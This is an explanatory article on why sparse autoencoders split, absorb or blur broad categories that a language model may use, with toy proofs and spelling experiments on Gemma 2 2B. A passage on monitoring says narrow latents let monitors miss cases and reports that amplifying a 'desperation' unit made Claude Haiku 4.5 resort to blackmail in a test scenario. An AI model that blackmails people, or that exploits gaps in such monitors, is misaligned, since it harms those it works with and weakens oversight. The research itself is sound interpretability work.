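# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Match the Abstract Categories a Language Model Uses?

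## Sparse autoencoders and the question of missing categories

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can label. Ideally, each part stands for one concept, such as French text or the name of a city. SAEs became a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because they find these parts without anyone listing the concepts in advance. However, the resulting set of concepts can have odd gaps. A large SAE may have one part for commas, another for periods and a third for question marks, but none for punctuation in general. If the language model treats all those marks alike at some point in its computation, the SAE has missed the category the model uses there.

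### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model built at the AI company Anthropic, whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one per neuron. These vectors were hard to interpret one neuron at a time. For example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

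Their alternative was to look for directions. A vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can be any weighted mixture of neurons. Suppose that each concept has a fixed direction $d_i$, and that the activation vector $x$ for a token is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ on this token, which is zero for most concepts on most tokens, and $b$ is a constant offset. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions.

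The formula does not limit the number of concepts to 512. When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example in which two concepts share a single number. Concept A adds 1 to the number and concept B subtracts 1. Reading positive values as A and negative values as B gives the wrong answer only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on 1 percent of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000. Three concepts fit in a plane in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A concept that occurs alone can be recovered perfectly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, as if none were present. Superposition therefore causes few errors as long as concepts are rare,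 which is why researchers searching for the directions look for *sparse* sums of them.

Some researchers now dispute that networks use much superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one modern language model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the number of neurons a model needs per token still grows with its size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model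 to the largest. If Cammarata is right, there is less need for an SAE to separate mixed concepts, but the problem of broad and narrow categories would remain. In the image networks Cammarata trained, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and in networks with more room that neuron split into neurons for specific cars.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

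$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. A latent has a row of encoder weights that decides when it fires, and a column of decoder weights, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

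$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{sparsity}(f(x))$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Bricken's team used an L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' activations. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the $K$ strongest latents on each token. For both kinds, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

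In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with L0 between 20 and 320. At an L0 of 40, a standard SAE explained 72 percent of the variance in the activations. The unexplained 28 percent could in principle also contain a category.

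The loss has no term for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues say their training does not use the directions' downstream effects, and they count this as an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check on the result. But it also means that training does not specifically favour the categories that later layers rely on. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call sparsity a proxy for interpretability. In their view, only the other term in the loss, reconstruction, is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

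Papers in this field often use "feature" both for an SAE's units and for whatever the language model itself represents. The ambiguity is usually harmless, but here it would hide the question of whether the two match. From here on, the *underlying model* is the language model whose activations the SAE was trained on. A *feature* is a property of the input that the underlying model represents, whether or not any SAE has found it, and a *latent* is a unit of an SAE. A latent is at best a candidate for a feature. Whether the underlying model is actually composed of features is a separate question, on which Bricken and colleagues were agnostic.

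### A dictionary without punctuation

*Towards Monosemanticity* was the first paper to report a category splitting into several. Its example was base64, a scheme for writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. With 512 latents, the SAE had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. With 4,096 latents, it had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces in a row. With 16,384 latents, there were many more base64 latents. The paper named this feature splitting, and conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs give a blurred summary of them.

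The base64 latents are good evidence that splitting can uncover distinctions that the model makes. The digit latent gives much less weight to digits as the next token than the letter latent does, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Otherwise, the two latents predict largely the same tokens. It is therefore unclear whether the narrow latents replace the broad one or whether the model has a general notion of base64 that the wider dictionary no longer includes.

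Bussmann and colleagues illustrate this worry with punctuation, a broad parent feature with narrower children. Sparsity pressure can lead an SAE to replace one punctuation latent with separate latents for periods, commas and question marks, since one specific latent can then do what would otherwise take two. Each new latent may be perfectly interpretable, but the dictionary no longer contains the category "punctuation mark", which they write "might be functionally used by the LLM".

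The general punctuation category is missing from the list of latents, but the information is not lost. According to the same paper, the punctuation direction is still part of each specific latent's decoder direction. A comma latent adds something like "punctuation, and specifically a comma" to the reconstruction, and a period latent adds "punctuation, and specifically a period". The reconstruction can therefore be excellent even though the dictionary has no entry for what those latents share.

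With the word "might", they offer a conjecture about what the language model does with punctuation, and the example does not test it. The paper's experiments measure other things, such as how well latents match known categories and how cleanly they separate from one another. Martin-Linares and Ling repeat the example slightly more strongly, saying the abstract category "may actually be the behaviorally relevant feature", but they don't test it either. It is quite possible that a model learned separately what tends to follow a comma and what tends to follow a period, with no step that depends on both being punctuation. In that case, the fragmented dictionary would be the accurate one.

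### Readable, represented, used

Three claims about punctuation are easy to run together:

- The category is *readable*: someone with access to the activation vectors can tell which tokens are punctuation.
- The category is *represented by a latent*: the dictionary has a unit that fires on punctuation marks in general and on little else.
- The category is *used*: later layers act on it, so that changing this one property inside the model, and leaving the rest alone, changes what the model goes on to do.

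Readability is the easiest to establish. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors. A probe for punctuation would very probably succeed, but that would be weak evidence of a shared category, because a probe that can pick out commas, periods and question marks individually can usually pick out the group too, whether or not the model groups them. A probe's failure is not conclusive either. In the example of two concepts sharing one number, no linear probe can account for more than half of the variance in either concept, and Shi and colleagues point out that such a low score need not mean the concept is absent.

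Being able to read a category from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see. Similarly, language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

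Finding a latent that tracks a concept also does not establish that the model uses it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that tracks whether the model is unfamiliar with a named person, film, city or song. Adding a large multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations, a technique called steering, raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent. But steering took the latent far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. When they set it to a value near the top of its natural range, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is therefore little sign that the latent ordinarily affects whether the model answers. Tests using natural values can also give a positive result. In a much smaller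 model, swapping the natural values of a set of 147 latents tied to singular and plural subjects between matched sentences transferred about 95 percent of the difference in the model's preference between verb forms.

A latent can also serve a different purpose than its label suggests. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary findings, describes two units that both fire on the word "green" when a model answers a question about the color of grass. The units come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what layers compute instead of rebuilding an activation vector. Similar-looking text activates both units, but inhibiting one changes the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other has no effect. The second unit does matter when the question is about the hexadecimal code for green.

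Showing that a sparse autoencoder is missing a category requires evidence that the category can be read from the model's activations, that the model uses it, and that it has no latent of its own. The absence of a punctuation latent is evidence only for the last of these.

### What depends on it

A missing parent category matters more when an SAE is used to explain a model's outputs than when it is used to catalogue what the model can tell apart. An explanation built from fragments of the category can give the wrong reason for an output even when every fragment is accurate. Suppose a model starts a new clause after any punctuation mark because it is a punctuation mark. An explanation built from comma and period latents would describe two unrelated rules and wouldn't predict what the model does after a semicolon.

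The same issue has higher stakes in monitoring. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers at the company use SAEs to find latents that are active in transcripts with worrying behaviour, and can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts. A monitor built on one narrow latent will miss cases that activate its sibling latents instead. A monitor built on a latent that the model does not act on can raise false alarms. Choosing the right unit can be hard. The May issue describes several units related to "desperation", many of them similar on the surface, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it. By Che and Li's standard, even this shows only that the unit can control the model's behaviour, not that the model uses it.

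Demand for this sort of knowledge has been growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and towards monitoring and investigating specific incidents. These investigations often require finding out which contextual factors drove a model's decision. To do that, an investigator needs to identify the category the model used, however general or specific it was.

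Fragments could do the most direct damage when someone edits the model. Switching off the comma latent to remove only what is particular to commas also removes, on commas, the share of the punctuation direction that the latent's decoder carries. Someone who wants to remove the model's response to punctuation in general must find every fragment, including any for marks too rare to have their own latent.

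## Why sparse training breaks broad categories apart

An SAE can fail to learn a general punctuation feature even if the model represents punctuation as a single direction, present on every punctuation mark. This is because the training loss is lower for a dictionary that splits punctuation into narrower features than for one that keeps the general feature.

### Two codes for a comma

Suppose the underlying model has a direction $p$ for punctuation, and directions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for what is specific to commas, periods and question marks. All four are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore everything else the model represents about the token, a comma's activation vector is $p + c_1$ and a period's is $p + c_2$.

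An SAE can encode the comma in two ways:

$$p + c_1 \;=\; 1\cdot p \,+\, 1\cdot c_1 \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first code uses two latents, one for punctuation and one for commas, each firing with strength 1, so its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The second code uses a single latent whose decoder direction lies halfway between $p$ and $c_1$, and its L1 penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both codes rebuild the vector exactly, so the reconstruction term is zero for both and they differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the single latent.

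The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from a rule that every decoder direction has length 1. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that without a rule like this, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the activations to match.

The encoder can produce the single-latent code. If the comma latent's encoder weights are $\sqrt{2}\,c_1$, the latent fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$ on commas and stays at zero on periods and question marks. Its encoder detects only the comma-specific direction, while its decoder writes both that direction and the punctuation direction.

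Treating periods and question marks the same way gives three latents, each easy to label, and no punctuation latent. The shared category survives only in the geometry. Any two of the three decoder directions have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(p + c_1)\cdot(p + c_2)}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whereas the separate directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ would have a cosine of zero. A researcher could notice from this that the three latents have something in common, but no single unit fires when that common element is present. This is feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it in terms of sets: the inputs that activated the broad latent are now divided among several narrower latents, with almost no overlap.

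SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest latents have no L1 penalty, but their training also favors merging $p$ and $c_1$ into one latent. If $K$ is 1, the two-latent code must drop either $p$ or $c_1$, losing half of the vector's squared length, while the merged latent loses nothing. If $K$ is larger, merging frees a latent for another property of the token, which lowers the reconstruction error.

### Why small dictionaries keep the category

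Even if fragments always score better, narrow SAEs have broad latents because they lack room for the fragments. Suppose the three marks are equally common and the dictionary has only one latent for them. The latent's best direction is the average of the three vectors, $p + \tfrac{1}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$, scaled to length 1. The result is roughly a punctuation latent, which fires on all three marks and recovers two thirds of their squared length.

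With two latents, one can represent commas and the other both periods and question marks. This halves the error, and no other pair of directions lowers it further. With three latents, each mark has its own and the error is zero. A fourth latent could represent $p$, but using it would only raise the penalty. A general punctuation latent alongside the specific ones therefore doesn't minimize the loss at any width. The small dictionary has a broad latent only because it lacks room for more specific ones, and the broad latent disappears once there is room.

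So we can infer little about the underlying model from splitting alone. As Shi and colleagues also point out, a finer set of latents could reflect structure in the model, but it could also improve the score without recovering additional features.

Dorrell shows that, given enough latents, this pressure keeps splitting categories down to individual data points. If a token activates two latents with different decoder directions, a third latent pointing straight at that token's vector can replace them with less total activity, because the direct path is shorter than two steps in different directions. With enough latents, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty has one for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the SAE's constant offset. Vectors close enough to the offset need no latent. This result is hard to reconcile with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an SAE with unlimited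 latents would return the model's true features. However, practical SAEs have far fewer latents than this limit requires.

### A punctuation latent with holes

Most broad categories have members too rare to get their own latents. Semicolons and dashes might be examples. In the simplified picture, the activation vector for these rare members is just $p$, so the dictionary needs a latent that writes $p$.

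Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one latent for punctuation in general and one each for commas, periods and question marks, which together make up 90 percent of punctuation. If the general latent fires on every mark, as its label would suggest, two latents are active on the common marks and one on the rare ones, an average of 1.9. If it fires only when none of the specific latents does, exactly one latent is active on every mark. The average falls to 1.0, and the L1 penalty falls from 1.9 to about 1.37. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

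Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The broad latent still exists, but the specific latents fire in its place in most cases. This is arguably more misleading than a clean split, because a researcher who looks at the tokens where the broad latent fires most strongly will see semicolons and dashes and may reasonably label it "punctuation", although it doesn't fire on nine out of ten punctuation marks.

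Their paper also contains a proof that the loss rewards absorption by degrees. Take a parent direction $p$ and one child direction $c$ that appears only together with $p$, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When only the parent is present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 and the child latent stays off. When both are present, the parent latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the child latent with strength 1. The output is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$, which is correct for any $\delta$. But the total activation is $2 - \delta$, so increasing $\delta$ lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, until $\delta$ reaches 1 and the parent latent no longer fires when the child is present.

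In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1 instead of from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. The conclusion also holds when all decoder directions are held at length 1, because the total activation is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1.

Shi and colleagues point out a more serious limitation. The proof only compares SAEs within a single family, with perpendicular directions, fixed strengths and no biases. It shows that SAEs in that family do better when they absorb more, but it doesn't show that the best SAE overall absorbs.

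Dorrell's result fills much of this gap. It applies to any solution to the L1 problem with unit-length decoder directions, however the data arose. If one latent fires only when another does, some small adjustment lowers the loss, unless the two decoder directions are identical. A parent latent and its child therefore cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary. On this view, absorption is splitting with one extra latent, for "punctuation that is none of the above". Dorrell's analysis is also idealised, because it assumes the best possible activations for each token, which a real encoder may not be able to compute.

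The prediction holds in at least one real SAE. Dorrell examined an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents when the text resembled the training data. Violations did appear on French Wikipedia and computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active on English text, fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired.

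Absorption may also be hard to remove through training. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that a hierarchy of concepts creates absorbing solutions that are partial minima, meaning that adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot improve them. In its example, one latent fires on Border Collies and another on the other three dog breeds.

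### Toy experiments on absorption

Researchers have no agreed list of a language model's features, so it is hard to be certain that an SAE has got them wrong. They therefore build artificial data from directions they chose and check whether an SAE recovers those directions.

Chanin and colleagues represented four features as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did, still on 5 percent of inputs, and changed nothing else. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features. The other two features each still had a clean latent. This is good evidence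 that the hierarchy between the first two features caused the problem.

Bussmann and colleagues ran a larger version with features arranged in a tree, using 20-dimensional data and an SAE with 20 latents. A child could occur only if its parent did, and on average about 1.23 features were active at a time. In the standard SAE, parent latents were again inactive when their children were active, and the decoder directions of parents and children were very similar. An SAE with a nested training objective recovered the tree almost exactly from the same data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises the earlier toy studies as showing that ordinary SAEs generally recover the features in favourable conditions but fail in structured ways when the features form a hierarchy.

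In a real language model, the punctuation component might be stronger on some commas than on others, and a single comma latent can't adjust it separately from the comma component. The resulting error is small. If the punctuation component drops to 0.75 while the comma component stays at 1, the single latent still recovers 98 percent of the vector's squared length.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary. The parent latent no longer always switched off when the child was present, but it acted mostly as a small correction. It fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.22 when parent and child were both present at full strength. When the parent's strength then fell to 0.75, it didn't fire at all. They call this weakened firing partial absorption. It also occurred without a strict hierarchy: when the child appeared without its parent 5 percent of the time,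 the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both. A test that counts a latent as active whenever it is above zero would miss partial absorption.

### Composition

Feature composition, in which an SAE merges separate features into one latent, can happen without any hierarchy among the features. Suppose each input combines one of three colours with one of three shapes. An SAE could use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for each input. It could also use nine latents, one per combination, such as "red triangle", with only one active for each input. The encoder's bias can set a threshold so that red alone doesn't activate the "red triangle" latent. As in the comma example, both codes reconstruct the input exactly, but using one latent per combination lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same effect, with a lower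 L0 and an unchanged reconstruction loss, as a problem because it prevents an SAE from finding a set of atomic features.

Composition also loses broad categories. "Red" and "triangle" are now each spread over three latents, as punctuation was. The "red triangle" latent has a cosine of 0.5 with both "red square" and "blue triangle". In effect, it has two parent categories, "red" and "triangle", and the dictionary has no latent for either.

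But composition takes up more space than splitting does:

| | Separate latents: width | L0 | L1 | Merged latents: width | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting (three marks) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Absorption (10 percent rare marks) | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Composition (three colours, three shapes) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes separately takes 200 latents, while representing every colour-shape combination takes 10,000. A dictionary of limited size doesn't have room for every combination of features, so one would expect composed latents mainly for common combinations. Splitting and absorption need no extra latents in these examples, so limiting the width is less effective at preventing them.

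The toy evidence for composition is also weaker. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used data built from sets of composed features and a model with only two hidden dimensions. A reader objected that the first dataset did not have the structure the authors had assumed, and an author agreed in the comments that the SAE there "isn't really learning" composed features. Chanin and colleagues cleanly recovered four independent features, but this doesn't count against composition either, because their SAE had exactly four latents and so had none left to represent combinations.

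### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Narrow dictionaries split and absorb less than wide ones, but they distort broad categories in a different way. In the example with only one latent for three marks, the best direction was $p$ plus a third of each child, which has a cosine of about 0.87 with $p$, the true punctuation direction. Anyone who used it to add "punctuation" to the model's activations would also add a little of the comma, period and question mark directions.

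In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use the term hedging for when a latent covers part of a second, correlated feature instead of representing one feature cleanly. This happens when there are too few latents to represent every feature separately, because covering part of the second feature reduces the reconstruction error. Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term.

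They demonstrated it with the smallest possible SAE, which had one latent for two features. They tried several relationships between the features:

- When the second feature occurred only with the first, on 20 percent of the first feature's appearances, the latent mixed in the second at about a quarter of the weight of the first. A higher L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture made the latent fire no more often.
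- When the two were positively correlated but could occur separately, the latent also mixed them. Here a strong enough L1 penalty restored the correct direction.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent took on a *negative* amount of the second feature, and the penalty again made no difference.
- When they were independent, the latent was correct. The SAE's constant offset, however, picked up a share of the missing feature.

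An SAE with a latent for each feature learned the correct directions in the two cases where the features were correlated but not hierarchical. In the hierarchical case, a second latent would have led to absorption. Widening the dictionary therefore replaces one distortion with the other for a parent feature and its child.

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, while absorption changes only one of the two in each latent. The parent's encoder gains an exception for cases the child covers, and the child's decoder picks up the parent's direction, but the parent's decoder and the child's encoder stay correct.

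The hedging paper used this difference to look for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old latents contained components of missing features, they should lose those components once the features get their own latents. The old latents did move, most in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The effect shrank as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. A real SAE may therefore be too narrow for some features and wide enough to absorb others.

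### The wrong number of active latents

Choosing L0 badly has a similar effect, even when the dictionary is wide enough. Researchers have usually treated the choice as a matter of preference, trading sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present, and that setting it lower corrupts the dictionary.

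Their simplest toy model had five features, each present 40 percent of the time, so two were present on average. The first was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, these components became negative too.

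In a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with L0 set to 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary containing exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who compared the two by the usual measure, reconstruction at a given sparsity, would reject the correct one. In a simplified case, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low.

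Setting L0 too high also mixed features together, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5. An SAE learned the right features when its L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, but it never fully recovered when its L0 started too low and was raised.

The correct L0 is harder to determine for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions overlap, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The researchers caution that their measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some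 latents and too low for others.

Parent and child features are strongly correlated, so a low L0 should be especially bad for broad categories. A low L0 may also have contributed to one of the absorption results. Chanin and colleagues reported that absorption still happened in a toy SAE with no L1 penalty, which kept an average of two latents per input. But the probabilities they give imply about 2.14 features per input, so that SAE's L0 was slightly too low.

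In an SAE with an L1 penalty, changing L0 would not bring the punctuation latent back, because every active latent still adds to the penalty. In an SAE that keeps only the $K$ strongest latents, a large enough $K$ would remove the penalty for using two latents on a comma. Both codes in the toy example would then reconstruct the vector perfectly and have the same loss, so training would have no reason to choose the hierarchy. Real SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, so a slot saved on a comma can be used to reconstruct more of the activation. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their experiments on language models that changing the width or sparsity is not enough to solve absorption.

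### What the loss leaves out

The loss scores each activation vector separately, which *C²R* (2026) identifies as the root cause of both splitting and absorption. An SAE can encode commas with one latent and periods with another with little sparsity penalty, and nothing in the loss rewards it for using a shared latent to represent what they have in common. When the reconstructions are equally good, the sparsity term is either lower with the separate latents or the same either way.

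The loss also doesn't depend on what later layers do, so two models that use punctuation differently can end up with the same dictionary. Suppose both produce identical activation vectors at the layer the SAE is trained on. In the first model, a later layer responds to $p$ and treats all punctuation alike. In the second, later layers respond only to $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The SAE gets the same data from both, so it would learn the same fragments, which describe the second model's computation fairly well and the first's poorly. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because this kind of training would split them anyway. By the same reasoning, splitting is not evidence that the model uses the broad category either.

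## Fragmented categories found in language models

There is no agreed list of a language model's features, so researchers studying missing categories need another way to tell where a category applies. Spelling is convenient because anyone can tell which words start with S.

### "Starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the first letters of two example words and asked it for the first letter of a third, a task the model does well. They recorded the activation vector at the third word, trained a probe on 80 percent of the words to predict the first letter from this vector, and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they looked for the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. Usually one or two latents clearly stood out.

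They tested hundreds of SAEs, most of them from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the model. They used its dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at many levels of sparsity. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

No SAE's letter latents performed as well as the probe. At low L0, the latents had high precision but low recall, so nearly every word they fired on started with the right letter, but they missed many words that did. They caught most of the right words at high L0, but also fired on many wrong ones. Precision and recall were best balanced at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 varied by letter, and the sparsest SAEs did best for a rare letter such as Z.

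In an SAE on layer 3 with an L0 of 59, one latent seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it stays at zero on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

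To see whether the model relied on that contribution, they set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

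For the word "short", there is evidence for all three parts of the claim. The probe detects that the word starts with S, the latent for S doesn't activate, and the model uses the probe's direction to answer. Because that direction was fitted to S words in general, the result is also some evidence that the model handles "short" in the same way as other S words. But the prompt asks about spelling, so the result doesn't show that the model uses first letters when writing ordinary text.

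They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting another letter's latent to its usual strength. In the best SAEs on layers 7 to 9, this moved a substantial share of the probability to the new letter on average, but the answer switched completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a letter's latent can't change anything on a word where it is already off. Narrower SAEs worked better, and the best L0 was between 75 and 150.

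### Counting the gaps

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. Its denominator is the number of words whose first letter the probe gets right. A word counts as absorbed if it also meets two conditions:

- None of the letter's main latents fires. A letter can have several, because some split in a harmless way, such as into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. A further latent counts as a main latent if adding it to a small classifier raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
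- One other latent has the largest effect on the answer, by a margin of at least 1.0, and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because it leaves out main latents that fire weakly and cases where absorption is spread across several latents. They measured absorption only up to layer 17 because the model copies the letter to the position where it will answer around layer 18, and changes at the original word's position have little effect after that.

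The cosine condition is weak, though. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and about one in nine random directions in a space that large would pass. Most absorbing latents had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, but the metric doesn't include the check that made the "short" example convincing, which was removing the probe's direction to see whether the effect disappeared. A counted case therefore shows that a latent affects the answer, but only suggests that it does so because it carries the letter.

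*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeated the measurement in 2026 on 36 other SAEs for layer 12 of the same model, using nearly 169,000 tokens. Its probe was 95.8 percent accurate. This version requires the absorbing latent to supply at least 40 percent of the activation vector's component along the probe's direction, a criterion that replaces switching latents off. This is better evidence that the latent carries the letter, but it doesn't test whether the model uses it.

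The results below cover five of those SAEs. "Top-K" SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token, and "ReLU" SAEs use an L1 penalty. The letter latent is the latent best aligned with the probe.

| SAE | Words absorbed | Letter latent: precision | Letter latent: F1 | Letters on which one latent fires for at least half the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 latents, L0 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
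| Top-K, 65,000 latents, L0 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents, L0 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents, L0 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents, L0 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.9 |

Removing absorption does not make a latent a good match for its category. At an L0 of 40, widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised absorption tenfold. Raising L0 to 160 nearly eliminated absorption, but more than half of the tokens that activated the letter latents then started with a different letter. At an L0 of 640, absorption was gone, but a typical letter latent fired on at least half of the words starting with each of about nine letters.

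An SAE can also have a low absorption rate and still miss a category. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of their letter's words. These SAEs score well on absorption because no other latent fired in place of the main ones on the missed words. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) leaves absorption out of its audit of general quality measures because absorption diagnoses one specific failure.

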